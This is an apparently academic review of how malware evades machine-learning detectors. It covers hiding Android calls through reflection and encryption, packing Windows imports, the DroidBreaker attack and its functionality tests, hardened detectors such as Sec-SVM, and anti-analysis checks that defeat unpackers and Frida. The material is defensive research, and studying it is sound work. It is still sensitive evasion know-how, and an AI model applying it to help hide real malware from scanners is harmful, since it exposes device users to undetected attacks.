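All 22,761 features of the hardened detector of 2018 are Windows functions, so it could not use byte sequences, section sizes or certificates if a program hid its imports. Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not mention packing. They accepted a program as benign only if no engine on VirusTotal flagged it, which gives their labels a similar bias to those of EMBER2024. That rule probably excluded many legitimate packed programs, and if so, the false alarm rate of 11.8 percent doesn't cover them.

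Suppose an attacker packs a malicious program and the loader needs only five imports. The attacker can then add the other imports of any benign program that uses the same five functions, so that the two programs have the same vector. If the five are common functions such as GetProcAddress, the attacker will have many benign programs to choose from.

As with the two messaging apps, no detector that uses only these features can tell the two programs apart. Adversarial training on the packed malware can find the feature vector the two programs share and label it malicious, although it is labeled benign in the ordinary training data. A monotone detector that flags the packed program with no features added also flags every benign program that imports the five functions.

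An attacker with a suitable packer can easily remove imports as well as add them. Under the rule of Incer and colleagues, the defender would then have to stop using imports as features, which would leave the 2018 detector with no features.

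## Can features be removed automatically without breaking the malware?

A packer removes a program's features in bulk, but an attacker who wants to hide particular calls has to edit the program itself. The best argument for ignoring removals is that such edits break the program. *OFEI* (2021), a paper on attacking Android detectors, applies this argument to encrypting a function call as well as to deleting it. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues also restricted their attack to additions so that the malicious part would keep working. They copied code from benign apps into the malware.

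An app can hide a call and still make it work by storing the function's name in encrypted form and looking up the function at run time. But replacing calls this way can also fail, and it often did when software made the changes automatically.

### How an edited app breaks

Researchers normally have only the finished app, so their tools unpack it, rewrite the compiled code and build a new app. Each step can introduce faults. Scano and colleagues examined the software behind an earlier attack, presented in Li and Li's *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020), and traced its failures to several causes.

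The software renamed a component in the code that referred to it, but not in the code that defined it. Android then looked for a class that did not exist, and the app failed when it tried to use the component.

Other edits caused type errors. Compiled Android code keeps its working values in numbered slots called registers, some of which can't hold text. When adding a web address, rather than hiding one, the software sometimes wrote it into one of these registers. Android's verifier, which checks the code of each class as it loads, then rejected the class.

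Reflection broke some function calls, because the obfuscation software also tried to hide functions that its lookup method could not find. Those calls fail with an error instead of running the function. A tester will notice if the app crashes, but if the app handles the error and continues, the only symptom is that the malware no longer does something it used to do.

The obfuscation tools of the 2010s also failed often. Hammad, Garcia and Malek (2018), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on the Effects of Code Obfuscations*, ran 3,000 benign and 3,000 malicious apps through seven tools and obtained 73,362 altered apps. They counted an app as runnable only if it behaved like the original. When they also considered the order of events, between 0 and 62 percent of the altered apps both installed and ran. On the same collection, the average detection rate of the leading antivirus products fell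 from 87 to 67 percent. Antivirus products can scan apps that don't run, so that fall probably includes many apps that were no longer useful to an attacker.

### Why installing without a crash is weak evidence

Pierazzi and colleagues define what it means for an app to keep working. If z is the original app and T(z) the altered one, then, in slightly simplified notation,

τ(T(z)) = τ(z) for every test τ in Υ

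where Υ is a list of tests that the researcher chooses. The condition is only as strong as the list. If the only test is whether the app installs, an app whose malicious part never runs again will pass.

Opening an altered app and tapping around is a weak test of whether the malware still works. Malicious code often runs in a background service that shows nothing on the screen, and random taps reach only a small part of an app's code. Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks and found that none had been tested by comparing the function calls of the original and altered apps. Li and Li tested 10 of their 800 altered apps, setting aside two whose originals did not run in the emulator. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed. They concluded that keeping the malicious behaviour intact needed more research.

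Scano and colleagues built a stricter test for their attack, DroidBreaker, which hides and adds features. They ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone, since some malware behaves differently in an emulator. Software operated both versions in the same systematic way for four minutes and recorded calls to functions for storage, networking and communication between components. An altered app passed if it had no fatal error, ran none of the code inserted to add features, and called every function recorded for the original.

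They applied the test to three other attacks. Two of these, the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues and AdvDroidZero (He and colleagues, 2023), only add features.

| Attack | Changes | Installed | No fatal error | Made the original's calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | Hides and adds | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Li and Li | Hides and adds | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after one repair | Adds | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
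| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | Adds | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | Adds | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

Li and Li's attack software produced no apps from the new malware, so Scano and colleagues tested apps that Li and Li had published. All of these apps installed, but 42 of the 50 they ran had lost some of their behaviour.

Attacks that only add features also did poorly. Pierazzi and colleagues had argued that their additions were safe because the added code sits behind a condition that is never true. As published, their software built only 4 of 100 apps against one detector and none against another. After two repairs the apps ran, but 18 of 50 did not make all the original calls. (*DroidBreaker* gives 32 successes in its results table, which matches this count, but 38 in its text.) How carefully the software edits an app seems to matter more than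 whether it adds or removes features.

One reason to be cautious about this comparison is that Scano and colleagues designed both the test and the attack that did best on it. Some of the older software's problems also came from mismatched versions of Android's development tools. The test included only 50 apps, so a success rate of 92 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 81 and 97 percent.

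The test compares which functions an app calls but not the arguments it gives them, so malware that sends its messages to the wrong number after modification would still pass. The test also provides little evidence about malware that waits longer than four minutes, or for a command from its operator, before doing anything harmful.

The four failures, however, are weak evidence that hiding features breaks malware. Two of the apps lost essential files when the researchers' tool unpacked and rebuilt them, even when nobody changed anything in between. The monitoring software could not record all the calls for the other two, so nobody knows whether they still worked. Malware authors have an easier task than the researchers because they can edit their source code instead of taking apart a finished app.

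### A table of effects

Each of DroidBreaker's experiments used 100 malicious apps chosen at random from those the detectors had caught. Scano and colleagues excluded packed apps, partly to avoid crashes unrelated to the attack, so the 46 successes apply only to malware that wasn't packed.

DroidBreaker hides calls, component names and network addresses, but it only adds permissions and never removes them. It also leaves some calls unhidden. Scano and colleagues did not try to hide certain kinds of function because the altered app would crash. In the experiments where they knew the detector, they also left in any feature that would have taken more than five separate edits to remove.

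To choose among the possible changes, they record what each one does to the feature vector. The record is a table E with a row for every feature and a column for every change. An entry is +1 if the change adds the feature, −1 if it removes it, and 0 if it has no effect. If t is a list of ones and zeros that marks the chosen changes, the new vector is

x′ = x + Π(E t)

where Π prevents any entry of the result from leaving the range of zero to one, for instance when two changes add the same feature.

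Their example has three features and two possible changes. The app has only the second feature, so x = (0, 1, 0). The following table fits their description:

| Feature | In the app | Effect of change 1 | Effect of change 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Change 2 hides feature 2, which contributes most to the malware score, but adds feature 3 as a side effect. For a detector that sums weights w, the effect of each change on the score is wᵀE. In the example this is (−0.5, 0), which weights of −0.5, 1 and 1 would produce. Hiding feature 2 lowers the score by 1 and adding feature 3 raises it by 1, so only change 1 helps the attacker.

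Hiding the call in the SMS app changes the score in the same way. It removes a weight of 3 and adds w, the weight of the reflection feature, so the attacker gains nothing if w is 3. Hammad and colleagues saw this kind of effect in commercial products, which were more likely to flag apps whose direct calls had been replaced by reflection. But a presence feature counts only once, so after the first hidden call has added the reflection feature, hiding a second call lowers the score by that call's full weight.

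Pierazzi and colleagues had considered it generally infeasible to work out side effects in advance. But Scano and colleagues found that, for Drebin, they could fill in the table just by matching feature names with the names in each change.

Under the addition-only threat model, no change that leaves the malware working has a −1 in its column of the table. DroidBreaker's columns have −1 in the rows for calls, component names and addresses, and in most cases the altered malware still made its original calls. In the rows for permissions, its columns have only 0 and +1.

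### How well DroidBreaker evades detectors

Scano and colleagues first gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and allowed changes to at most 50 features. They tested Drebin and Sec-SVM, a variant by Demontis and colleagues that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Both detectors used 10,000 features, and the apps dated from 2014 to 2018.

DroidBreaker evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM every time, and needed to change an average of only 1.0 and 6.2 features, respectively. That is as few as a feature-space attack changes when it edits the feature vector directly, without producing an app. Pierazzi and colleagues' repaired attack also evaded both detectors every time, but it changed 20.7 and 26.6 features and made the apps 24 percent larger on average, compared with 0.17 percent for DroidBreaker.

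In the other experiments, the attacker knew nothing about how the detector worked and could only submit altered apps and read the score, up to 40 times per app. In the newer of two app collections, the training apps dated from 2017 to 2019 and the test apps from 2020 to 2022. One detector, APIGraph, groups related system functions, so replacing one function with a similar one has less effect. The table gives evasion rates in percent, including adjusted rates that account for apps that no longer work.

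| Detector | DroidBreaker, 10 queries | DroidBreaker, 40 queries | Adjusted | AdvDroidZero, 40 queries | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 95 | 96 | 88 | 31 | 18 |
| Sec-SVM | 95 | 95 | 87 | 33 | 19 |
| APIGraph | 66 | 85 | 78 | 30 | 17 |

The adjustment multiplies each rate by the share of tested apps that kept their behaviour, 92 percent for DroidBreaker and 56 percent for AdvDroidZero. This assumes that apps evading the detector break no more often than the rest.

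The DroidBreaker attack altered an average of 328 components per app when it had no knowledge of the detector, compared with 8.6 when it did. The same share of apps kept working in both cases. This makes the result more convincing, because an app with only nine small edits might keep working by luck.

### Commercial scanners

Scano and colleagues also submitted altered apps to VirusTotal, with ten attempts per app. On average, 27 percent of about 70 scanners flagged the original malware and 13 percent flagged the altered versions.

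Every altered app needs a new digital signature. To measure the effect of that signature alone, the researchers re-signed the original apps without changing anything else. The share of scanners that flagged them fell to 22 percent, so re-signing accounts for 5 points of the 14-point drop. It accounts for most of the drop in Joker, one of the six malware families listed. Joker apps set off an average of 23 scanners before any change, 14 after re-signing and 8 after DroidBreaker's changes.

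The other nine points come from hidden and added features together, and the additions could explain much of them. Hammad and colleagues found that adding permissions and intent filters to the manifest, without touching the code, lowered a product's detection rate by 28 percent on average. Even in the family that benefited most, an average of six scanners still flagged the altered malware.

### What the removals contribute

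DroidBreaker's evasion rates do not show how much removing features helps an attacker. Its search picks the changes that lower the score most, and Scano and colleagues do not report how many of those changes hid a feature and how many added one. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a version of the attack that only removes features.

Attackers can evade every detector in the study without removing any features. In Herzog and colleagues' experiments, the strongest attack that only added features evaded Drebin and Sec-SVM every time. DroidBreaker evaded Drebin by changing a single feature, which may often have been an added one with a large negative weight.

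AdvDroidZero only adds features, but that may not fully explain the gap between it and DroidBreaker in the table above. The two attacks also search in different ways, and AdvDroidZero copies in whole blocks of code, altering an average of 9,317 components per app on the newer collection. Many of those changes may have made it less effective.

Scano and colleagues did not test a monotone detector, which would have shown whether removing features can cause evasion. Adding features can never lower such a detector's score, so any evasion must come from a removal.

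### Is functional removal still an open problem?

Scano and colleagues presented DroidBreaker in June 2026. Later that year, Herzog and colleagues wrote in their paper on MalSets that removing malware features from real programs without breaking them "remains an open problem". Yet in the same paper, they cited *DroidBreaker* to support their claim that removal and obfuscation are feasible.

Part of the contradiction comes from two meanings of "removal". It can mean taking a capability out of the program, for example by deleting the instruction that sends a text message. Malware that depends on the capability then stops working, however good the tool is. It can also mean taking an entry out of the extractor's output while the program keeps the capability. Scano and colleagues call this obfuscation and mark it with −1 in their table.

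The formal threat model of Herzog and colleagues uses the extractor's output. If E(z) is now the set of features that the extractor finds in app z, they require

E(z) ⊆ E(T(z))

so every original feature must still be in the output after the change. A call hidden behind reflection breaks this rule just as a deleted call does, and they say so themselves when they exclude obfuscation. Under their own definition, then, DroidBreaker does remove features from working malware.

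The sentence about the open problem can be read more charitably. It follows a claim about what MalSets can withstand, so it may mean that nobody knows how to defend against removals. It may also mean that no method can remove whichever features an attacker chooses. This second claim would be correct, since DroidBreaker leaves every permission request in place, and malware that needs a permission still has to declare it.

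Software can now automatically remove calls, component names and addresses from unpacked Android malware without breaking it, and it succeeded for about nine in ten of the apps tested. Packers could already do much the same to imports in Windows malware.

We don't yet know how many features of one app an attacker can hide at once. The lowest score a monotone detector can give a piece of malware depends on all the malware's removable features together. DroidBreaker's results show that some features of working malware can be removed, but it stops as soon as it evades the detector, so they don't give the complete list for any app.

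## What can a detector still see when the code is hidden?

Hidden code still has to run, so the app needs visible code that looks it up, decrypts it or loads it. A detector can use this visible code as a feature. The defender can also try to recover the hidden features by working out what a disguised call does or by running the program. Both approaches catch some hidden malware, but benign developers hide code too, and malware can often detect that someone is examining it.

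### What hiding leaves behind

Hiding code can leave traces such as reflection calls, the short import tables of packed Windows programs, and calls to a class loader, the part of Android that loads new code into a running app. An app that decrypts its text or code usually calls a cryptography library or contains its own decryption routine, and the encrypted data has high entropy.

As in the SMS example, a trace can offset what the attacker gains by hiding a call. But the trace counts only once, however many calls the attacker hides, so it helps most against malware with only one or two incriminating calls to hide.

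Other traces are mismatches, such as the components that Konfety's manifest declared but its visible code lacked. *DroidSieve* (Suarez-Tangil, Dash and colleagues, 2017) describes an Android detector that looks for many of these. It checks whether a file with an image extension is really a program or a second app, and whether an app's component names match its package name. It also compares the date of the developer's signing certificate with the date of the signature, because a certificate created just before signing suggests that a tool repackaged the app automatically.

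Some mismatches are a poor fit for monotone detectors because an attacker can hide them by adding things to the app. A short import table stops being short when the attacker adds imports, and an app that requests the SMS permission without visibly using it no longer stands out once it contains an SMS call that never runs. Because these additions remove the trace feature, the extractor isn't monotone and the guarantee fails even against attackers who only add. A call to a class loader doesn't have this problem, since additions can't erase it.

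An attacker can also hide one trace behind another. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues examined Malgenome, a collection of 1,260 malicious apps, and the obfuscated versions of those apps that Maiorca and colleagues had made. The table gives the percentage of apps in which each item was visible.

| Visible in the app | Original | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Android's SMS functions | 20.8 | 0 |
| Call that reads the SIM card's serial number | 50.6 | 0.1 |
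| Dynamic code loading | 19.6 | 0 |
| Native code | 54.1 | 0.2 |
| Reflection | 67.6 | 99.2 |
| Permission to read contacts | 36.3 | 38.8 |

The signs of dynamic loading and native code disappeared along with the sensitive calls, presumably because the obfuscator hid them all behind reflection. Reflection was the one trace left in nearly every app. The permission to read contacts was as common as before.

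### Benign apps leave the same traces

How much a trace reveals depends on how often benign apps have it. If features were independent of each other, the best weight for a trace in a detector that adds up weights would be

w = log( P(trace | malware) / P(trace | benign) )

The weight is positive only if the trace is more common in malware. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues measured several traces in more than 100,000 apps and found this ratio to be unstable. The next table shows the percentage of apps containing each trace. It first compares the benign and malicious apps collected for Marvin, an earlier detector, and then compares benign apps vetted by the security company McAfee with the malware in the DREBIN collection.

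| Trace | Benign (Marvin) | Malware (Marvin) | Benign (McAfee) | Malware (DREBIN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic code loading | 0.4 | 2.0 | 32.2 | 7.0 |
| Reflection | 39.4 | 40.1 | 74.1 | 56.0 |
| Native code | 3.7 | 6.4 | 49.6 | 19.5 |
| App package disguised as another type of file | 0.02 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 6.3 |

In the Marvin data, dynamic loading is 4.6 times as common in malware as in benign apps, which gives it a weight of about +1.5 (using natural logarithms). In the other comparison the ratio is reversed, so the weight is about −1.5. A monotone detector trained on the apps in that comparison would ignore dynamic loading.

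The age of the apps probably explains part of the reversal. The McAfee apps date from 2012 to 2016, while most of the other collections date from 2012 and 2013. But detectors in use face the same problem, since a trace becomes less useful for spotting malware as honest developers adopt the technique that leaves it. Disguised app packages were a more consistent sign, as they were more common in malware in both comparisons. Honest developers have many reasons to load code at run time but few to disguise an app package as a picture.

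*Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared how benign and malicious apps use renaming, text encryption, reflection and packing. The sample, collected in 2016 and 2017, contained 114,560 apps: 26,614 from Google Play, 65,666 from six Chinese app stores and 22,280 malicious apps. Renaming was slightly less common in malware, at 63.5 percent, than in apps from the Chinese stores. Packing was more common in malware and in the Chinese stores than on Google Play. Almost no benign apps encrypted their text, but malware did so more often. Reflection was about equally common in benign and malicious apps.

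Google Play apps and malware did differ in which functions they called through reflection. Google Play apps most often called a function for passing messages within an app. Developers checked that the function existed before calling it, so that the app would still work if it didn't. Malware most often called a basic text function that doesn't need reflection. The next most frequent, with 2,142 uses, was the function that gives access to text messaging. Which function an app calls through reflection is therefore more useful for detection than whether the app uses reflection.

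More recent figures suggest that obfuscation in general is very weak evidence of whether an app is malicious. Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store*, trained classifiers to recognise obfuscated code and applied them to 548,967 apps last updated between 2016 and 2023. They classed 56 percent of the apps as obfuscated. The share rose to about 66 percent for 2023, and was around 93 percent among the 1,000 most popular apps.

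Niroshan and colleagues' rates for individual techniques are less reliable. They found encrypted text in 63 percent of the obfuscated apps, or about a third of all apps, whereas Dong and colleagues found almost none. Growth in the use of encryption can't explain the gap, because the rate was already as high in the apps from 2016 to 2018. Niroshan and colleagues also attributed 41 percent of the obfuscated apps to ProGuard, a free tool that renames and optimises code but does not disguise its control flow, the order in which the code runs. Yet they found disguised control flow in 81 percent of the obfuscated apps. Some of these classifications must be wrong, unless many of the apps contain libraries that someone else obfuscated separately.

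Packing is more informative, but only in some markets. For *To Unpack or Not to Unpack*, Asghari and Zhao (2025) downloaded apps from two stores in the summer of 2024. They identified a packer in 58.8 percent of the 7,913 apps from a Chinese store, but in only 2 percent of the 4,428 apps from a store with mostly non-Chinese apps. They recognised packers by known names and files, so they may have missed custom ones.

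If half the malware in each market were packed, packing outside China would be 25 times as common in malware as in ordinary apps (0.5/0.02). In the Chinese store it would be only 0.85 times as common, so packing would be very weak evidence that an app is benign. A detector therefore can't give packing a single weight that suits both markets. Windows detectors have the same problem because legitimate Windows software is often packed.

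### Tests of DroidSieve and RevealDroid

Each trace is weak evidence on its own, but a detector can combine many of them with features that hiding the code doesn't change. DroidSieve combines permissions, calls, mismatches and the contents of an app's other files. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues trained it on undisguised malware, tested it on the obfuscated Malgenome apps, and then repeated the test with Drebin's features. The table shows the percentage of obfuscated malware detected with each set of features.

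| Malware in the training data | DroidSieve's features | Drebin's features |
|---|---|---|
| Original Malgenome apps | 92.4 | 0 |
| DREBIN collection, which includes Malgenome | 100 | 11 |

Drebin's features did far better in the DexGuard experiment by Demontis and colleagues, where every detector caught at least 90 percent of the obfuscated malware. The two experiments used different learning algorithms, training data and obfuscated files. But permissions were still visible in both, so the score of zero in the other experiment can't mean that obfuscation had hidden every feature. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues found that the classifier with Drebin's features relied heavily on text such as web addresses, which is easy to hide. The features that remain visible protect a detector only if training gave them enough weight.

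DroidSieve's high scores should also be discounted somewhat. The training data contained the original versions of the obfuscated apps in the test set, and new malware would be harder to detect. The benign apps were also newer than most of the malware, so the classifier may have learned to tell old apps from new ones.

When the training data included obfuscated malware, DroidSieve caught 99 percent of the remaining obfuscated apps. Its most important feature was whether the developer signed the app within about a day of creating the signing certificate. This feature had ranked twelfth for the original malware. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues attribute its importance to malware authors who repackage apps with automatic tools. However, the researchers who produced the obfuscated versions also had to sign them again, so the feature may partly reflect that re-signing.

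*Lightweight, Obfuscation-Resilient Detection and Family Identification of Android Malware* (Garcia, Hammad and Malek, 2016) describes RevealDroid, a detector that counts an app's calls to Android functions and examines its native code. RevealDroid also sorts reflective calls into three groups, depending on whether it can identify both the class and the function, only the function, or neither, and uses the number of calls in each group as a feature. If an attacker hides an SMS call behind an encrypted name, the SMS count falls by one, but the count of unresolved calls rises by one.

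Garcia and colleagues tested RevealDroid on 1,188 malicious apps they had disguised with DroidChameleon, using renaming, encryption and call indirection. It caught 95 percent of them, compared with 98 percent of undisguised malware in a separate test. Its average F1 score fell further, from 96 to 85, mainly because the share of benign apps it classified correctly dropped from 88 to 72 percent.

Obfuscation can't have caused those extra false alarms, because the researchers didn't disguise the benign apps. A more likely cause is the training data, which contained about nine malicious apps for every benign one in the test with disguised malware and fewer than five in the other test. RevealDroid therefore handled these techniques better than the fall in its F1 score suggests.

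Reflection was not among the techniques in that test. In another test, RevealDroid caught all 1,109 malicious apps that the researchers had disguised with reflection. That result is hard to interpret because the detector had trained on the researchers' entire collection, which may have included the original versions of those apps. The test also contained no benign apps with similar reflection, so RevealDroid might have flagged any app that used reflection heavily.

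Neither detector faced an attacker who knew which traces it looks for. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues acknowledge that malware could imitate the features of benign apps and that an unusual encryption scheme might not raise a file's entropy by much.

### Working out what a reflective call does

An extractor can try to recover the call behind reflection instead of treating the reflection as a trace. It works backwards from the reflective call to find the text that names the class and function. DroidRA, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) describe in *Taming Reflection*, then replaces the app's reflective calls with ordinary ones. If that succeeds, any extractor can read the hidden call, and its entry in the feature vector goes back to one.

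The main obstacle is encryption. *Ripple* (2016), a paper on a rival method, points out that DroidRA resolves a call only if the names are constants in the code. Dong and colleagues measured how often a backwards search like DroidRA's succeeds. It recovered the function for 65.7 percent of reflective calls in apps from Google Play, 50.2 percent in apps from the Chinese stores and 27.1 percent in malware. The rate was lowest in malware because most of the names there came out of decryption functions.

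The analysis failed to resolve about 73 percent of the reflective calls in malware but only 34 percent of those in Google Play apps, so these failures are useful evidence. A defender could define a combined feature, "calls the SMS function or makes a reflective call that the analysis cannot resolve". Hiding a visible SMS call behind reflection would not remove this feature, because the analysis would find either the SMS call or an unresolved call.

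Many benign apps would have this feature too. If a benign app had five reflective calls, and each were resolved independently at the Google Play success rate of 65.7 percent, the chance of at least one unresolved call would be 1 − 0.657⁵, or 88 percent. Calls in the same app tend to resemble each other, so the actual figure is probably lower. RevealDroid counts the unresolved calls, which separates an app that has one from an app that has fifty.

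Resolving reflection also does little for tools that need a complete map of an app's code. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) compared the results of 13 static analysis tools on 1,000 apps from 2023 with the functions the apps executed in a test run. On average, the tools missed 61 percent of those functions. FlowDroid, the tool that DroidRA extends, missed an average of 1,294 functions per app at its most inclusive setting, and DroidRA missed 1,295.

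Much of the missing code belonged to libraries or frameworks that start an app's functions without any visible call, and resolving reflection doesn't fix that. The result is less relevant to a detector such as Drebin, which lists the calls in the code regardless of how the app reaches them. Samhi and colleagues also didn't monitor Android's own functions, so their figures don't show how many hidden SMS calls DroidRA would recover.

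### Unpacking

Resolving calls doesn't help if a packer has encrypted the code that contains them. An unpacker runs the app, waits for the packer's loader to restore the original code, and copies that code out of memory so an extractor can read it.

Asghari and Zhao tried to unpack 120 apps protected with Ijiami, a commercial Chinese packer, using Youpk, an unpacker whose developers say it supports Ijiami. Youpk recovered no code from 86 percent of the apps, and the code it recovered from the rest was incomplete or depended on native code. DexHunter, an unpacker built for older versions of Android, failed completely on a separate group of 20 packed apps.

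Many packers defeat these tools by checking for known unpackers and shutting the app down if they find one. Newer packers also decrypt each piece of code only when the app needs it, so the whole program may never be in memory at once. The experiment is a harsh test of unpacking in general, since it used mostly one packer and several old tools, and two unpackers from 2025 were not publicly available. But it does show that a defender can't count on an unpacker that worked a few years ago to work now.

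Partial unpacking still helps a monotone detector, because each recovered call can only raise the malware score. Unpacking can also raise the scores of benign packed apps, so a detector trained only on packed files would need a new alarm threshold.

### Running the program

Run-time analysis records what a program does, no matter how its file stores the code. *DexLego* (2018) notes that Android has to resolve each reflective call to a specific function, even when the name was encrypted in the file. DexLego collects this information while the app runs and replaces the reflective calls with direct ones. Run-time analysis can also observe code that an app downloads after it starts, which no unpacker can find in the original package.

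But running an app shows only what it does during that run. Samhi and colleagues gave 1,000 apps random input for five minutes each. On average the apps executed 8 percent of their functions, and half executed less than about 4 percent. These figures exaggerate how much behaviour the test missed, because apps include large libraries and use only parts of them. But malware can evade such a test by not running its malicious code, even if the rest of the app runs.

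Scylla, a family of Android malware, uses Android's scheduling service to start its malicious code only under certain conditions, so a test run that doesn't meet them records nothing suspicious. Static analysis did not reliably detect what the test run missed, since only 4 of the 13 tools found a path to where the malicious code starts. Chistyakov and colleagues could rely on a log of actions that only gets longer, but malware can still wait to act until the recording ends.

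An app can also check whether it is being analyzed. Suo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Android Dynamic Analysis Tools to Combat Anti-Runtime Analysis*, tested six analysis tools on apps that check for emulators, debuggers, monitoring software or changes to their own code. They started with 993 benign and 991 malicious apps and could measure how much code ran in 1,615 of them. Each app received 50,000 random inputs per run, with and without each tool's modifications. With all six tools, less code ran than in the unmodified apps, although the researchers had expected a good tool to disable some of the checks and so let more code run.

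The comparison can't separate apps that detected a tool from apps that the tool broke. Suo and colleagues counted every failed installation or crash as zero percent of the code, and one tool, from 2013, could hardly handle modern apps. DroidDissector, a tool from 2023, came closest to the unmodified apps. So the study shows that these tools don't overcome the checks, but not how much malware escapes detection because of those checks.

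Resisting observation doesn't prove bad intent either. Asghari and Zhao found that 28 percent of the apps from the Chinese store, and 8 percent of the others, crashed or shut down when the researchers used Frida, a popular monitoring tool. When they launched apps from the Chinese store under Frida, 34 percent of the packed apps and 15 percent of the rest crashed or shut down.

Purifire leaves the app packed and works from inside the operating system's kernel. When the app checks its environment, Purifire changes the result to hide Frida. This let Frida work on packed apps that had previously blocked it, but an analyst has to write rules by hand for each version of a packer.

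Run-time analysis is also slow. DroidSieve needed a median of 2.5 seconds to extract an app's features, so a five-minute run takes about 120 times as long. A defender with many apps to check may therefore have to run only those in which a static detector finds hidden code but too little other evidence for a verdict.

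## How do detectors hardened against additions fare when features are also removed?

A defender who cannot run every program depends on the static detector's first verdict, which hardening should make difficult to overturn. Since 2017, researchers in several studies have attacked hardened Android detectors with methods that can remove features as well as add them, and most of the detectors did badly.

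An attack that removes features can succeed because of the removals, because it searches better than the attacks used in training, or because it changes more features. Only the first is evidence against the addition-only assumption, since an attacker who searched better or changed more features might have defeated the same detector using additions alone.

### A comparison that isolates removal

Demontis and colleagues compared two simulated attackers. One could add any feature, and the other could also remove features from the code, but not from the manifest. Both edited feature vectors without building apps, and both could change the same number of features.

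The main target, Drebin, scores an app by adding up the weights of its features, so the best attack is easy to find. The attacker ranks all features by the absolute size of their weights and works down the list, removing present features with positive weights if they come from the code and adding absent features with negative weights. The attacker stops when the budget of changes runs out. No other set of the same number of changes would lower the score further.

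In the SMS example, the malicious app scores 6 and the alarm threshold is 4. Suppose the detector also has two features typical of benign apps, with weights of −1.5 and −1, and the app has neither. An attacker who can only add features must add both to lower the score below the threshold, to 3.5. An attacker who can also remove features can lower it to 3 with one change, by hiding the SMS call.

Both attackers find the best possible attack, so any gap between them comes from removal, not from differences in search or budget. However, the simulation favours the attacker who removes features, because it lets every feature change independently and so ignores side-effect features such as reflection.

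The paper shows the gap only as pairs of curves in a graph and gives no numbers for it. It reports that, at a 1 percent false alarm rate, an attacker who knew the detector completely could reduce Drebin's detection rate to 60 percent by changing two features. It doesn't say whether that attacker could remove features.

### Sec-SVM and its bounded weights

Drebin is easy to evade because a few of its features have very large weights. Demontis and colleagues designed a variant, Sec-SVM, that learns in the same way (with a support vector machine, or SVM) but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper bound:

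w_lb ≤ w_k ≤ w_ub for every feature k

If an attacker changes K features, the score can then fall by at most K times the largest weight:

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ K · max |w_k|

This limit applies equally to removals and additions. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in Drebin and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. A malicious app that scores 5 points above the threshold could evade Drebin with two changes but would need at least ten to evade Sec-SVM. In the experiment, Sec-SVM's detection rate fell to 60 percent only after 15 changes, compared with two for Drebin. DroidBreaker, which builds real apps, also had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM.

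Different kinds of changes also hurt the two detectors most. Demontis and colleagues listed the five features that the attack changed most often in each detector. All five were additions for Drebin, such as a call that reads the text of a message, and removals for Sec-SVM. The most frequent of these removals was a call that looks up the phone's network operator, which 46 percent of the malware contained.

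This is because Sec-SVM's bounds allowed larger positive weights than negative ones, so an attacker gained little by adding a benign feature and more by hiding a malicious one. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with PDF files, where training against insertions made a network more vulnerable to deletions. Sec-SVM's designers, however, chose the bounds by simulating an attacker who could both add and remove features, which may be why it held up as well as it did.

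The bound also has a weakness that the experiment doesn't show. It limits the damage per changed feature, which is useful if each change takes the attacker some work. But packing or class encryption can remove many features in one step, so needing 15 changes instead of two is no obstacle to an attacker who packs the app.

### A detector that reads only the manifest

Demontis and colleagues also trained a version of Sec-SVM on manifest features alone, to test whether a detector is more secure if attackers can't remove any of its features. They assumed that manifest features can't be removed, so they attacked this version only by adding features. Even without an attack, it detected significantly less malware than the others.

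The detector caught less malware and still did not gain features that attackers have to keep. Of its 10,000 features, 8,904 were names of application components, which software can now change automatically, and only 243 were permissions. Without the component names, the detector would have had about 1,100 features and would probably have caught even less.

### Six detectors and 26 attacks

The largest comparison of attacks on hardened detectors is Li and Li's *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*. They used two collections of Android apps. One had 5,615 malicious and 42,333 benign apps from the DREBIN collection. The other had 15,467 malicious and 91,295 benign apps from late 2017, which they took from the app archive Androzoo. They trained six neural network detectors on each:

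- an ordinary network
- a network hardened with rFGSM, the best method of Al-Dujaili and colleagues
- a network hardened with Adam, another gradient method
- a network hardened with a mixture of four attacks, using whichever gave the highest loss for each app
- a combination of several networks (an ensemble), hardened with the same mixture
- a version of this ensemble whose member networks each trained on a different attack

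Li and Li then attacked each detector in 26 ways, using 800 malicious test apps. Most of the attacks edited feature vectors. Many of the apps they published from one of the attacks later failed the functionality tests in *DroidBreaker*.

The rFGSM detector in this study differs from the 2018 version because Li and Li let every method hide calls and network addresses and rename components during training, as well as add features. The results therefore show how the 2018 training method performs when training includes removals, which ought to be an easier test for the detector. They don't show how a detector trained only on additions would perform when features are first removed.

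"Removal" has an unusual meaning here because most of the features an attacker could remove were component names. Such names made up 8,619 of the 10,000 features, while only 251 features came from the code.

The table shows the percentage of malware that the rFGSM detector caught under some of the attacks. The three projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks follow the gradient but spread their steps differently. PGD-ℓ1 changes one feature at a time, while the other two shift many features slightly and round the result.

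| Attack | Changes it may make | DREBIN apps | Androzoo apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97.3 | 98.1 |
| BGA | Adds | 97.3 | 98.1 |
| BCA | Adds | 60.8 | 39.0 |
| Older greedy attack | Adds | 58.5 | 39.0 |
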